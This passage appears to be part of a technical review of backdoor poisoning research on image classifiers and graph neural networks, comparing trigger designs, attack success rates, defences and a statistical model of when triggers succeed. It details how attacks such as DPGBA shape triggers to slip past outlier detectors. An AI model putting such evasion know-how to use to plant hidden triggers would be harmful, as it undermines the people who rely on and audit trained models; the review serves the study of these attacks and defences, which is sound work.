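The slope works less well for deep networks. In the 2021 preprint of *Backdoor Learning Curves*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues reported that a steeper slope always went with a more effective backdoor in their simple classifiers, but warned that the underlying calculation tends to be unstable in deep models. For the 2024 version, they estimated the slope by training ResNets with a small weight on the poison and measuring the change in test loss, then rescaled the result so that 0 means no learning and 1 means the fastest possible.

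Networks with the same slope can have very different attack success rates (ASR). Two ResNet-18 networks trained for 10 epochs on ten ImageNet classes both had a slope of 0.9955, but ASR was 42% with 5% poison and 88% with 15% poison. This is partly because the rescaling squeezes steep slopes together. A fall in loss of 100 per unit of b becomes 0.994, and a fall of 1,000 becomes 0.999. The slope also describes only the effect of the first trace of poison, whereas ASR depends on the network's final state.

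Measuring the change over the whole curve, from b = 0 to b = 1, did not fully solve this. On this measure, a ResNet-18 trained for 50 epochs with 5% poison scored 0.928 with a success rate of 53%, while the one trained for 10 epochs with 15% poison scored slightly lower, 0.919, despite its 88% success rate. Average loss can fall a long way even when some triggered inputs keep their original label.

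### What the network has stored

A network that responds to a red square on new photographs may have learned that exact square, any small red shape, or something broader. The usual ASR test does not distinguish these possibilities because it applies the training trigger unchanged. Chen and colleagues' results on blended cartoons already hinted at this difference, since the same networks responded more often when the cartoon was stronger in the test than in training.

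Feng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Lilith*, measure this directly. They train a network on a single trigger and then test it both with that trigger and with a family of related triggers that were absent from training. The trigger generalisation gap is

gap = max(0, ASR with the training trigger − average ASR with the unseen triggers)

A gap near zero means the backdoor extends to the whole family, and a large gap means the network has learned something specific to the training trigger.

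With a ResNet-18 and 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, Feng and colleagues obtained very different gaps depending on the unseen triggers:

| Trigger used in the test | ASR | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The training trigger | 99.5% | – |
| Variants matched to its internal representation | 97.1% | 2.4 |
| Random variants from the same restricted family | 75.0% | 24.5 |
| Variants from outside that family | 10.1% | 89.4 |

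The last figure is about what guessing among ten classes would give, so the network had not learned to react to just any unusual change in the image. It had learned more than the exact training trigger, though, since even the random variants from the same family worked three times out of four.

Feng and colleagues attribute the difference to the network's internal representation, and argue that a new trigger works if it moves the input to the same part of representation space as the original trigger does. Screening random variants for this property raised their attack success rate from 75.0% to 93.5%. But a more evenly spread sample of the same family reached 91.4%, and the constraint listed for that sample only limits how far variants may differ from the original trigger, without requiring their representations to match. Closeness to the original trigger may therefore account for some of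 the effect.

The gap stayed small in other settings. Across five image datasets and five network architectures at 1% poisoning, the average ASR for matched variants was between 92.9% and 99.9%, and never more than 3.5 points below the ASR for the training trigger. But Feng and colleagues had designed their trigger to generalise. Most of the other attacks they compared also had a high ASR with the training trigger but lost more when the trigger changed. Two triggers can therefore look equally well memorised on the standard test even though the network has learned a broader rule from one than from the other.

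Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that many patterns unlike the original trigger can activate the same backdoor. They computed a "backdoor direction" inside the network by subtracting the average representation of clean images from that of triggered images. In a CIFAR-10 network backdoored with a BadNets patch, they moved the representations of 100 clean images along this direction without changing the images themselves. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to about 90% at 60% of the full distance, and to almost 100% at the end.

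Abad and colleagues then looked for small changes to each image that would produce a similar shift. In ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with four kinds of backdoor, these alternative triggers worked 92% to 100% of the time. After the networks were repaired with two existing defences, the original triggers had an ASR of only 8% to 21%, but newly fitted alternatives still worked on 63% to 87% of images. If these alternatives use the same backdoor, a low ASR for the original trigger does not show that a defence has removed what the network learned.

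Another possible explanation is that the alternative triggers act as adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to cause a particular mistake. Even a network without a backdoor is vulnerable to these, and they are fitted to each image separately, as the alternative triggers are. Abad and colleagues do not report running the same search on networks that never had a backdoor, so it is unclear how much of the 63% to 87% comes from the poison.

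Some of their other results make the adversarial explanation more plausible. A standard adversarial method that didn't use the backdoor direction succeeded on at least 97% of images in three of the four CIFAR-10 networks. On both CIFAR datasets, the networks trained with WaNet's warping trigger had learned their trigger least well, with ASRs of 54% to 64%, but the alternative triggers worked best on them, at 99% to 100%. If the alternatives depended on how well a network had memorised the original trigger, we would expect them to work worst on these networks.

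The experiment with the backdoor direction is better evidence that the network stores the trigger as a shift in its representation. It shows that such a shift is enough to produce the target label, but not that every image change producing that label relies on what the network learned from the poisoned data.

### The measurement the outlier claim needs

The most direct test of Zhang and Dai's claim is to plot attack success rate (ASR) on new inputs against the number of poisoned samples, once for an outlier trigger and once for an in-distribution trigger. If the outlier trigger is easier to memorise, its curve should rise earlier. Each trigger must be the same in training and testing, and both curves need the same model, training time and underlying pictures. The test also needs a baseline from a clean network, because an in-distribution trigger such as a hat might shift some inputs towards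 the target class even without poisoning.

This is close to what Cinà and colleagues measure by raising the weight on the poisoned samples, and to Khaddaj and colleagues' feature strength, which is the effect of adding one more poisoned sample. Learning speed is a useful supplement if the experimenter also checks the final attack success rate (ASR). The generalisation gap instead measures how far the trigger can change before the network stops responding to it.

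Most attack papers report ASR at one or two poisoning rates. ASR depends on how easily the network learns the trigger, but also on how much poison it received, how flexible the model is and how closely the test trigger matches the training one. Attacks with ASRs near 100% at one poisoning rate can also differ widely at a lower one. When Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, a BadNets patch and two clean-label attacks, SIG and CL, all had ASRs above 99%. At 1%, the patch still reached 99.5%, while SIG fell to 62.1% and CL to 54.4%.

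## What did the experiments on graph networks find?

The claim about outlier triggers comes from work on graph neural networks, which handle data such as citation databases. In a citation database, each paper is a node, each citation is a link, and each node has a list of numbers called features, such as how often certain words occur in the paper. To classify a paper, a graph network repeatedly combines the paper's features with those of its neighbours, a step called message passing. An attacker can therefore change the network's answer for a paper without editing it, by linking a few invented nodes to it. These nodes, with their features and the links among them, form the trigger.

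In the graph experiments, an invented node could have features much larger than those of real nodes, whereas an image patch can only use colours that a pixel can hold. A graph trigger can therefore be more of an outlier than an image trigger.

### Success and detection on PubMed

Zhang and Dai began with three existing attacks. SBA, the earliest, attaches the same small random graph to every poisoned node. One version copies the trigger's features from real nodes, and another draws them from a Gaussian distribution with the mean and variance of the real features. SBA doesn't adjust the trigger to make the attack work better. GTA trains a second network, called a generator, to produce a separate trigger for each node, and rewards it only for the attack's success. UGBA also uses a generator but penalises it when the trigger's features point in a different direction from those of the node it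 attaches to. UGBA also selects which nodes to poison.

The experiments used an autoencoder to find outliers. An autoencoder is a network that compresses each node's features and links and then tries to reconstruct them, and it reconstructs rare kinds of node less accurately than common ones. The 3% of nodes with the highest reconstruction error were removed from the training graph, and the same threshold was applied at test time.

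Zhang and Dai first tested this on PubMed, a network of 19,717 medical papers in three classes. They poisoned 40 nodes with triggers of three nodes each and trained a graph convolutional network (GCN), a standard design. GTA had an ASR of 86.6% and UGBA 92.3%, but outlier removal reduced both to 0%. The two versions of SBA reached only 30.4% and 32.0%, and removal barely changed these figures (29.6% and 31.7%). Zhang and Dai based their claim on this pattern, in which only the easily detected triggers worked well. They added that an unconstrained generator finds the shortcut without help.

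The zeros are less informative than they look, because even a clean network should have an ASR slightly above zero. In *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) removed all of GTA's triggers from PubMed and measured an ASR of 3.8%. Zhang and Dai probably counted an attack as a failure whenever the detector removed its trigger. If so, the 0% measures how well the detector works, not what the network had learned.

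SBA's 30% on PubMed is also hard to interpret, because guessing at random among the three classes would give 33%. Zhang and Dai do not report how often a clean network assigns nodes with SBA triggers to the target class, so the attacked network may have learned very little from SBA.

### A trigger designed to blend in

Zhang and Dai then built an attack whose triggers pass the detector, called DPGBA (Distribution Preserving Graph Backdoor Attack). Its generator minimises a sum of three terms:

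attack loss + α · detectability + β · memorisation loss

The attack loss is low when triggered nodes receive the target label. The second term uses another network, trained to distinguish triggers from typical clean nodes, and the generator does better when this network fails. The weights α and β set how much the last two terms count.

The memorisation loss favours triggers that make the network's internal representations of poisoned nodes similar to one another, so that the network is trained on a consistent pattern. It also favours triggers that make these representations more similar to those of clean nodes in the target class than to those of nodes in other classes.

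The main experiment used PubMed, Cora (2,708 papers), Flickr (89,250 images linked by shared properties) and OGB-arxiv (169,343 computer science papers). Zhang and Dai poisoned 10 nodes in Cora, 40 in PubMed, 160 in Flickr and 565 in OGB-arxiv, again with three-node triggers. They tested GCN as well as GraphSAGE and GAT, which combine information from neighbours differently, and trained each design five times. The table gives the average ASR with and without outlier removal.

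| Attack | Cora | PubMed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBA, copied features | 35.2% / 34.7% | 33.8% / 33.3% | 0% / 0% | 36.0% / 35.0% |
| SBA, Gaussian features | 45.3% / 44.1% | 34.4% / 33.5% | 0% / 0% | 43.4% / 42.3% |
| GTA | 91.6% / 0% | 88.1% / 0% | 88.6% / 0% | 92.5% / 0% |
| UGBA | 95.1% / 0% | 92.5% / 0% | 94.9% / 0% | 98.2% / 0% |
| DPGBA | 96.7% / 93.9% | 92.6% / 91.8% | 96.4% / 94.8% | 95.1% / 92.4% |

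Outlier removal lowered DPGBA's success rate by less than three percentage points on any dataset. Without removal, DPGBA was less successful than UGBA on OGB-arxiv (95.1% against 98.2%), but it matched or beat both outlier attacks on the other three datasets. A trigger that blends in can therefore be about as effective as an outlier trigger, at least when the attacker optimises it for that purpose.

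The results behind these averages varied by network. GTA beat DPGBA in four of the twelve combinations of dataset and network, including GCN and GraphSAGE on Flickr, where its ASR was above 99%. Its Flickr average is low because of GAT, where its ASR was 66.2% with a standard deviation of 35 points over five runs, so an unstable result on one network can reverse the order of two triggers.

The evidence that blending in makes a trigger less effective comes from experiments in which Zhang and Dai removed parts of DPGBA, using PubMed and OGB-arxiv. With no detector in use, removing the in-distribution constraint left the ASR about the same, because the memorisation loss had already compensated for the constraint's effect. Removing the memorisation loss but keeping the constraint lowered the ASR, and they report that it was then lower than the ASR of GTA and UGBA.

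One experiment on Flickr varied the weights α and β from 0.01 to 100 with a GCN. A higher α, which makes the triggers blend in more, lowered the attack success rate when there was no outlier removal, and a higher β raised it. This is closer to a controlled test than the comparison with SBA, because the attack stays the same and only α and β change.

However, constraining a generator tends to make its attacks less successful, whatever the constraint. The generator has fewer triggers to choose from, and a large α makes the attack loss a smaller part of its objective. Requiring every trigger to have an even number of links, for example, might also lower the ASR. Zhang and Dai's sweep does not include an unrelated constraint of similar strictness, so it cannot show how much of the drop in ASR comes from blending in.

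### Optimisation, size and rarity

The contrast between SBA and GTA has a similar problem. GTA's triggers are outliers, but they are also optimised and tailored to each node, while SBA's triggers are random and all the same. Zhang and Dai did not test a random trigger that is also an outlier, such as an SBA trigger with its features multiplied by ten, which could separate these influences. If rarity makes triggers easy to memorise, that trigger should do much better than an ordinary SBA trigger.

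The observation that unconstrained generators drift towards outliers suggests that rarity may help a trigger work, since GTA's generator could have stayed near the clean data and did not. But clean nodes occupy only a small part of a space with hundreds of dimensions, so an unconstrained generator might drift away from them even if rarity brought no benefit.

The size of the features also matters. Zhang and Dai point out that UGBA's penalty ignores size, and that its triggers end up with large features, which raise the ASR. Message passing explains why. Suppose a network averages each node's features with those of its neighbours. A paper and its three neighbours all have the value 1 for some feature, while papers in the target class average 3. Linking one trigger node with the value x gives the paper an average of

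(4 · 1 + x) / 5

A trigger node with the value 3, typical of the target class, raises this average only from 1 to 1.4. Raising it to 3 would take a trigger value of 11, which is probably far outside the clean range. A paper with more neighbours would need an even larger value.

An outlier trigger of this kind gives the network a stronger signal. The graph experiments don't include triggers of equal size that differ only in rarity, so, as with Cinà and colleagues' image triggers, we can't separate the effect of strength from that of rarity.

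### Triggers that work without being learned

The value of 11 raises another difficulty, because a trigger that gives a paper the same average as papers in the target class could mislead a network that has never seen a trigger. Liu and colleagues argue this algebraically for simplified graph networks with linear layers. For one layer, they solve for the features of a single added node that makes the attacked node's representation equal to that of a clean node in the target class, and they extend the argument to more layers. This attack needs no poisoned training data, so the network does not have to memorise the trigger.

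The same objection applies to DPGBA's memorisation loss. One of its two parts favours triggered nodes that resemble the target class, and a clean network could well misclassify such nodes too. The other part, which makes poisoned nodes resemble one another, is closer to what memorisation means here. Zhang and Dai control both parts with a single weight, β, so their experiments cannot show which one raises the ASR. It would help to attach DPGBA's triggers to test nodes and classify them with a network trained on the clean graph, but Zhang and Dai do not report such a test.

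Liu and colleagues ran something close to that test for GTA, removing outliers during training only and leaving the triggers on the test nodes. On Cora, CiteSeer (another citation network) and PubMed, the detector found every GTA trigger node that was linked to a poisoned node in the training graph, so the resulting networks should have had no chance to learn the triggers. The ASR was still 100% on Cora, 82% on CiteSeer and 97% on PubMed. On these three datasets, GTA's outlier triggers seem to work largely without being memorised.

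On Flickr and OGB-arxiv, however, the same removal brought GTA's ASR below 1%, so there the networks did need to train on the triggers. UGBA's results varied even more. When outlier removal found all its triggers during training, its ASR was still 100% on Cora, but only 16% on PubMed and 0% on CiteSeer. The tables also contain some contradictions. On Physics, a network of co-authors, outlier removal found none of UGBA's triggers but still reduced its ASR from 100% to zero.

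Zhang and Dai's only evidence of memorisation is the attack success rate (ASR). They show no training curves, which would reveal learning speed. They write that networks quickly memorise DPGBA's triggers, but they base this on DPGBA's total training time on OGB-arxiv, which was 61 seconds, compared with 38 for GTA and 42 for UGBA. That total includes training the generator, so it does not measure how fast the victim network learned the trigger.

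*MADE* (2024) gives training curves for backdoored and clean samples over the first ten epochs, in networks that classify whole graphs. Low loss alone did not reliably identify the poisoned graphs, unlike in many of the image experiments. Because the curves only compare poisoned graphs with clean ones, they don't show whether outlier triggers are learned faster than triggers that blend in.

A defence called RIGBD provides somewhat better evidence that networks do learn these triggers. *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* (2024), which introduced it, describes a backdoored graph network as one that memorises triggers. RIGBD removes links at random and looks for nodes whose predictions change a lot. If a network had fitted each poisoned node by that node's own peculiarities, cutting the link to the trigger should make little difference. Pan and Chen (2026), in *Universal Graph Backdoor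 Defense*, report that RIGBD reduced the ASR of attacks with added nodes to below 15% on all their datasets. This suggests that predictions for many poisoned nodes depended on the trigger, whether it was an outlier or in-distribution. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, however, RIGBD failed against GTA on Cora, leaving an ASR of 99.6%.

### How much poison does each trigger need?

A trigger that is easier to memorise should need fewer poisoned nodes. Zhang and Dai varied the number of poisoned nodes on Flickr from 40 to 200. The attack success rate rose steadily for both UGBA and DPGBA, and DPGBA remained comparable to the other attacks when outliers were not removed.

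*Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor Attack* (2025) reports broader experiments, which use graphs with several types of node, such as films and actors, and average the attack success rate (ASR) over three datasets and three networks.

| Attack | 1% budget | 3% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBA, copied features | 35.2% | 81.6% | 88.7% | 93.8% |
| SBA, Gaussian features | 31.5% | 85.4% | 90.5% | 94.4% |
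| GTA | 83.1% | 78.3% | 78.0% | 81.6% |
| UGBA | 85.0% | 94.3% | 96.2% | 95.3% |
| DPGBA | 95.6% | 97.1% | 97.5% | 98.5% |

With three times as much poison, SBA's random triggers overtook GTA's on PubMed, so SBA's low success there is not a fixed property of triggers that resemble clean data. At the 1% budget, networks needed more examples to learn SBA's triggers than GTA's, as Zhang and Dai's claim predicts. But DPGBA had the highest ASR at every budget. The results fit a simpler explanation, that optimised triggers need less poison than random ones, whether or not they are outliers. GTA's ASR hardly changed as the budget grew, perhaps because part of its success did not depend on the poison.

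Liu and colleagues also varied the number of poisoned nodes, with mixed results. On Cora, UGBA had an ASR of at least 98% at every level. DPGBA had 95% with 10 poisoned nodes, 87% with 20 and 93% with 40, and caught up with UGBA at 80. This roughly fits the idea that outlier triggers are easier to memorise, although DPGBA's dip at 20 nodes suggests the results are noisy. On PubMed, DPGBA was ahead with 20 poisoned nodes, at 100% against 92%, and about two percentage points behind with 160 or more.

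Clean-label attacks, which leave every label correct, are a harder test. Zhang, Ma and Dai (2026), in *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, adapted the three generator-based attacks to this setting on PubMed. With 100 poisoned nodes, the ASR was 38.4% for GTA, 64.2% for DPGBA and 71.1% for UGBA. DPGBA, whose trigger blends in, ranked between the two outlier attacks.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the low figures to competition from the clean neighbours. On Cora, they measured how often trigger nodes were among the three nodes that mattered most to the prediction for a poisoned node. The rate was 21% for GTA, 34% for DPGBA and 42% for UGBA. The three attacks rank in the same order by success rate on PubMed.

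Tripling the number of poisoned nodes to 300 changed each of the three success rates by at most half a point. If the networks were still learning the triggers from these examples, adding more should have raised the rates. The networks may have learned all they could from the first 100, or the triggers may partly work even on a clean network. Either way, the differences between these success rates are weak evidence about which trigger is easier to memorise.

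### Do the results replicate?

Liu and colleagues re-ran all four attacks with a GCN on six datasets. The table compares the ASR without any defence on the four datasets both studies used, with Zhang and Dai's GCN result first and the re-run second.

| Attack | Cora | PubMed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 94.6% / 100% | 88.8% / 98.7% | 99.9% / 100% | 83.6% / 97.5% |
| UGBA | 98.3% / 100% | 93.1% / 93.5% | 96.9% / 91.8% | 99.4% / 97.5% |
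| DPGBA | 97.7% / 96.3% | 92.3% / 95.0% | 98.8% / 87.1% | 95.6% / 92.6% |

In the re-run, DPGBA's success rate stayed high, within about three points of its earlier level on every dataset except Flickr. But GTA beat it by 4 to 13 points on four datasets and by less than a point on Physics, and matched it on CiteSeer. These results favour the outlier claim more than Zhang and Dai's own averages did.

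There are three reasons to be cautious about these results. Liu and colleagues took each attack's settings from its original paper, so the attacks may not have had equal budgets. Their OGB-arxiv results for GTA and UGBA have the same ASR and clean accuracy to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. The training-only removal also showed that some of GTA's success did not come from learning.

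The largest gap, on Flickr, probably has nothing to do with memorisation. After Liu and colleagues detected and removed nearly all of DPGBA's triggers, the ASR was still 86.1%, only one point lower than before. They attribute a similar result in a related experiment to networks' low accuracy on Flickr, where the networks put these nodes in the target class even without an attack. For GTA and UGBA, the ASR on Flickr fell to zero after removal, so those attacks presumably had different target classes. Checking the baseline for each attack would have exposed the problem.

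Another apparent replication, *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (Liu and Li, 2025), is not independent, because its success rates for ordinary training on PubMed appear to come from Zhang and Dai's paper. The rates match to the decimal, and the row for GAT, a single network design, contains Zhang and Dai's averages over three designs.

Liu and Li also tested the attacks on graph prompt learning, in which the user adapts a pre-trained network by training small additions to its input. On PubMed, DPGBA's ASR fell to 19.6%, GTA's to 21.3% and UGBA's to 38.2%, though the network was only 43.3% accurate even without an attack. GTA's ASR fell with the change in training method even though its trigger is an outlier, and both types of trigger seem to depend heavily on the kind of network their generator was trained against.

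### In-distribution by which measure?

Zhang and Dai tested DPGBA against six outlier detectors, and none lowered its attack success rate by more than 3.4 points. But each detector looks only for the kind of unusual node it was designed to find, and later studies found DPGBA's triggers by looking for something else.

Pan and Chen measured the cosine similarity between each node's features and the combined features of its neighbours. On PubMed, the average was 0.265 for clean nodes, 0.202 for UGBA's trigger nodes and 0.004 for DPGBA's. On OGB-arxiv, the averages were 0.835, 0.800 and 0.091. By this measure, UGBA's triggers blend in and DPGBA's are the outliers, the opposite of the autoencoder result. UGBA's triggers score higher because its penalty pushes each one to resemble the node it attaches to.

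If both measures are reasonable definitions of an outlier, the finding that UGBA beats DPGBA on OGB-arxiv supports the claim under one definition and contradicts it under the other. Triggers that satisfy both constraints don't seem much harder to learn. When Liu and colleagues combined the two methods, the attack success rate on PubMed was 93.8%, compared with 95.0% for DPGBA alone and 93.5% for UGBA alone.

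The Physics dataset is a different kind of exception. The autoencoder found none of GTA's triggers there, even though GTA does nothing to hide them, and the attack still had an ASR of 96%. By Zhang and Dai's definition, those triggers were in-distribution, and they worked without a memorisation loss. A more cautious reading is that the detector performs badly on Physics, whose nodes have 8,415 features each. If so, passing the detector would be weak evidence that a trigger blends in.

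### Triggers that resemble one another

DPGBA's triggers are also unusual as a group. Liu and colleagues found that trigger nodes in the same attack have far more similar features than clean nodes do. On Cora, nearly all of DPGBA's triggers had collapsed to a single set of features, although the generator could have made a different trigger for each node. Every trigger node also had the same number of links. A detector that checks nodes one at a time can miss all of these triggers, but a group of 40 nearly identical nodes would be implausible among PubMed papers. By searching for clusters of nearly identical nodes, Liu and colleagues found every DPGBA trigger in the training graphs of all six datasets, with few false alarms.

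Triggers that blend in may be harder to memorise unless they are similar across samples. If a trigger cannot be extreme, repeating the same pattern in every poisoned sample gives the network another way to learn it, just as an image patch has the same pixels each time. DPGBA's memorisation loss encourages this repetition by rewarding poisoned nodes that resemble one another.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* that a trigger must have enough influence on a node to change its label. The attacker can concentrate that influence in a few strong nodes or spread it over several weaker ones that act together. They measured the strength of individual nodes by hiding a node's features and recording how much its neighbours' predictions changed. To measure how closely nodes act together, they tested how well an autoencoder could reconstruct a node's hidden features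 from the surrounding nodes. On OGB-arxiv, GTA's trigger nodes stood out for their influence on neighbours, while DPGBA's were unusually easy to reconstruct.

This result need not conflict with Pan and Chen's finding that DPGBA's trigger nodes are unlike their neighbours, because an autoencoder can learn to predict an odd combination of nodes if it occurs many times in the same form. Yang and colleagues connect easy reconstruction with patterns that are easy to memorise.

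However, similarity between triggers cannot be specific to blending in. On Cora, GTA's triggers also collapsed to a single set of features, even though GTA has no in-distribution constraint or memorisation loss. Repetition is also not enough to make a trigger easy to learn, since SBA uses an identical trigger every time and needs far more poisoned data than DPGBA.

Liu and colleagues tried to make triggers more varied by penalising a generator for producing similar ones. On Cora, the attack success rate fell from 98.5% with a weak penalty to 59.4% with the strongest, which would fit the idea that the network relies on repetition. On PubMed it stayed above 99%, and on Physics it fell by less than four points. But even with the strongest penalty, their detector found nearly all the triggers, so the triggers had probably remained alike. The experiment therefore cannot show how well a network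 would learn triggers that differ from node to node.

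## What does statistical theory predict for a trigger that blends in?

In the graph experiments, outlier triggers were often also larger or better optimised, so we cannot tell how much of their success came from rarity itself. In a mathematical model, we can fix a trigger's size and vary only how rare the triggered inputs are. We can also study an ideal learner, which has unlimited examples and computing power and always gives the most probable label. Some triggers fail even on this learner, although it has no difficulty memorising anything.

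### When the target label wins

The 9,900 clean animal photographs in the earlier example contained no red squares. Suppose instead that 300 of them do, and that none of those 300 show dogs. Of the 400 photographs that now have a red square, only the 100 poisoned ones are labelled "dog". A learner that relies only on the square should not answer "dog", because it would be wrong three times out of four. If only 30 clean photographs had a red square, the 100 poisoned ones would make up 77% of the photographs with a square, and "dog" would be the best answer.

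Bayes' rule extends this count to any input x. Let p(x) be the density of clean inputs at x, or how common inputs like x are among clean data. Let q(x) be the density of triggered inputs at the same point, and r the poisoning rate. The number of clean training examples near x is then proportional to (1 − r) · p(x), and the number of poisoned ones to r · q(x). If all the clean examples near x have other labels, the probability of the target label there is

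P(target | x) = r · q(x) / (r · q(x) + (1 − r) · p(x))

This is more than one half when

q(x) / p(x) > (1 − r) / r

At a poisoning rate of 1%, the right-hand side is 99, and at 5% it is 19. In the example with 300 clean red squares, every poisoned photograph has a square and so do 3% of the clean ones. The ratio is therefore 33, which is below 99, so the target label is less likely than the true label. With 30 clean squares, the ratio rises to 330 and the target label is more likely.

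The condition is easier to meet where clean data are ambiguous. With two classes, if a share c of the clean examples near x already carry the target label, the ratio only has to exceed (1 − 2c)(1 − r)/r. For r = 1%, this threshold is about 20 when c = 0.4, compared with 99 when c = 0. When c is above one half, the ideal learner gives the target label even without any poison. Similarly, GTA's triggers worked on some graphs even after the researchers had removed them from the training data.

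Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, derive the same probability for an ideal classifier. They conclude that a high attack success rate (ASR) and unchanged clean accuracy are both easier to achieve when triggered inputs fall where clean data are sparse.

Suppose a trigger blends in so well that triggered inputs have the same distribution as clean ones. The ratio is then 1 everywhere, and where clean data never have the target label, that label is the most likely one only if poisoned samples make up more than half of the training data. A trigger that works at a low poisoning rate must therefore differ from clean data, unless it moves inputs to places where the target label is already common.

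This casts doubt on how well the DPGBA triggers blended in, since they reached an ASR above 90% on PubMed with only 40 poisoned nodes. If real networks behave roughly like the ideal learner, either a clean network would have misclassified many of the triggered nodes too, or the triggers were not strictly in-distribution, as the later detection studies also suggest.

### How far the trigger must move an input

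The simplest case has one measurement per input. Clean values follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the trigger adds a fixed amount d. The triggered values form a second Gaussian cloud of the same width, centred at d. Dividing one density by the other gives

q(x) / p(x) = exp(d · x − d²/2)

At the centre of the triggered cloud, where x = d, the ratio is exp(d²/2). The target label wins there if

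d > √(2 · ln((1 − r)/r))

The shift must exceed about 3.0 standard deviations at a poisoning rate of 1%, and about 2.4 at a rate of 5%. A shift of one standard deviation gives a ratio of 1.65, which is enough only if the poisoning rate is above about 38%.

When the target label is only just the more likely label at the centre of the triggered cloud, it is more likely for only half of the triggered inputs, so the ASR is 50%. For any shift d, the target label is more likely wherever x exceeds d/2 + ln((1 − r)/r)/d, and the ASR is the share of the triggered cloud above that point.

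| Shift (standard deviations) | Density ratio at the centre | ASR at 1% poisoning | ASR at 5% poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.002% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 10% | 32% |
| 3 | 90 | 49% | 70% |
| 4 | 3,000 | 80% | 90% |
| 5 | 270,000 | 94% | 97% |

Poisoning lowers clean accuracy only slightly throughout. The ideal learner gives the target label to at most 0.1% of clean inputs at 1% poisoning and at most 0.8% at 5%.

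On a single Gaussian measurement, a detector that discards the most extreme 3%, as Zhang and Dai's did, sets its limits at 2.17 standard deviations on either side of the mean. A trigger centred just inside that limit has an ASR of 15% at 1% poisoning and 39% at 5%. In this model, the attacker gives up most of the trigger's effect to pass the detector, even though the learner is perfect.

Real inputs have many measurements, and small shifts add up. If a trigger shifts the input by a vector η, and Σ is the covariance matrix that describes how clean data vary, the ratio at the centre of the triggered cloud is exp(A²/2), with

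A = √(ηᵀ Σ⁻¹ η)

A is the length of the trigger when each direction is measured in standard deviations of the clean data, and it replaces d in the table. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. If these varied independently, a trigger that shifted each of them by a tenth of a standard deviation would have A = 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5. At 1% poisoning, the ideal learner would then give the target label to 97% of triggered inputs, although no single pixel value would look unusual.

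Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are strongly correlated, so the true figure depends on the pattern. It is below 5.5 for a smooth change of brightness, which is common in photographs, and above 5.5 for fine grain, which is rare. This fits Zeng and colleagues' finding that triggers too faint to see still left excess energy at high frequencies.

### Contradicted triggers and slowly learned ones

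A trigger can fail in these calculations because clean examples with other labels outnumber the poisoned ones near the triggered inputs. If the density ratio is below the threshold, the original label is the correct answer for the poisoned dataset, no matter how quickly the network learns or how long it trains. A very flexible network might still fit every poisoned sample individually, as Network B did.

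A network can also be slow to learn a trigger that no clean example contradicts. The target label is then the best prediction on triggered inputs, but training may stop before the network learns to predict it, or the network may be too simple to express the rule.

Both kinds of failure appear in a bound by Wang and colleagues on the poisoned model's error. They assume that the trigger is the same shift for every input and long enough relative to the gap between the two classes. If one measures error as the absolute difference between predicted and true probabilities, the bound is

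error on triggered inputs ≤ (learning error + overlap) / r

The learning error is how far the trained model falls short of the ideal learner on the poisoned data. For many standard methods, it shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. The overlap is the probability that a clean example lies more than a quarter of the trigger's length from its class average, measured along the trigger's direction. It stays the same regardless of dataset size.

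The bound is too loose to give useful estimates of ASR. For a trigger of 8 standard deviations at 5% poisoning, the overlap alone adds 0.046/0.05, or 91%, to the bound, although an ideal learner in the table reaches an ASR of 97% at only 5 standard deviations. The bound is more useful for comparing triggers and separating the two causes of failure.

An experimenter could tell the two causes apart by keeping the poisoning rate fixed while adding data and training time. If the ASR keeps rising, the network was short of examples or time. If it levels off at a low value and rises only when the poisoning rate does, the clean data is more likely to be contradicting the trigger, although a network that is too simple would behave similarly. Zhang and Dai's claim is about memorisation, but either cause could have produced the lower ASR they measured when they made triggers blend in more.

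### Small triggers can be outliers

The overlap also determines which trigger of a given length works best. Wang and colleagues show that the best trigger points in the direction where the density of clean data falls fastest. If the clean data are Gaussian, that is the direction in which they vary least.

Suppose clean inputs have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another. A trigger of length 2 moves inputs by one standard deviation in the first direction, but by four in the second. According to the table, the attack success rate at 1% poisoning would be 0.002% in the first direction and 80% in the second.

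The two triggers have the same size and differ only in how rare they make the inputs, a comparison that the graph and image experiments lacked. For an ideal learner, the outlier trigger is far more successful. This advantage disappears when the triggers have the same A instead of the same size, because rarity and strength are then the same thing.

Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if, at a fixed poisoning rate, the poisoned model's error on both clean and triggered inputs shrinks as fast as a clean model's error when the dataset grows. For Gaussian data, the trigger's length must then grow roughly as √(ln n), where n is the number of training examples. A dataset of a million examples therefore needs a trigger about 22% longer than a dataset of 10,000.

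The result changes when clean data do not vary at all in some direction. Wang and colleagues prove that a trigger that shifts inputs in that direction then succeeds however small the shift, because no clean examples are shifted that way to counteract what the model learns from the poisoned ones.

The corner pixel in *BadNets* is such a direction, because it is dark in every clean image of a digit. Raising it from 0 to 1 on a scale of 255 would be invisible to a person, but no clean image has that value there. A small trigger can therefore be out of distribution. Photographs may also vary little in many directions, because their pixels depend heavily on one another, and Wang and colleagues explain invisible triggers this way.

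They also varied the brightness of a square patch in the lower-right corner of images. On MNIST's handwritten digits, a patch with a pixel value of 3 had an ASR of 91%, and one with a value of 30 had 99%. On CIFAR-10, a value of 15 gave 87% and 30 gave 99%. Clean accuracy on MNIST was only 89% with the faint patch, but 99% with the brighter one.

If the MNIST patch covered only pixels that are always dark, contradiction cannot explain why the fainter patch did worse. An ideal learner would have handled both patches equally well. The network or its training is the more likely cause, because a faint signal needs large weights to change the network's output.

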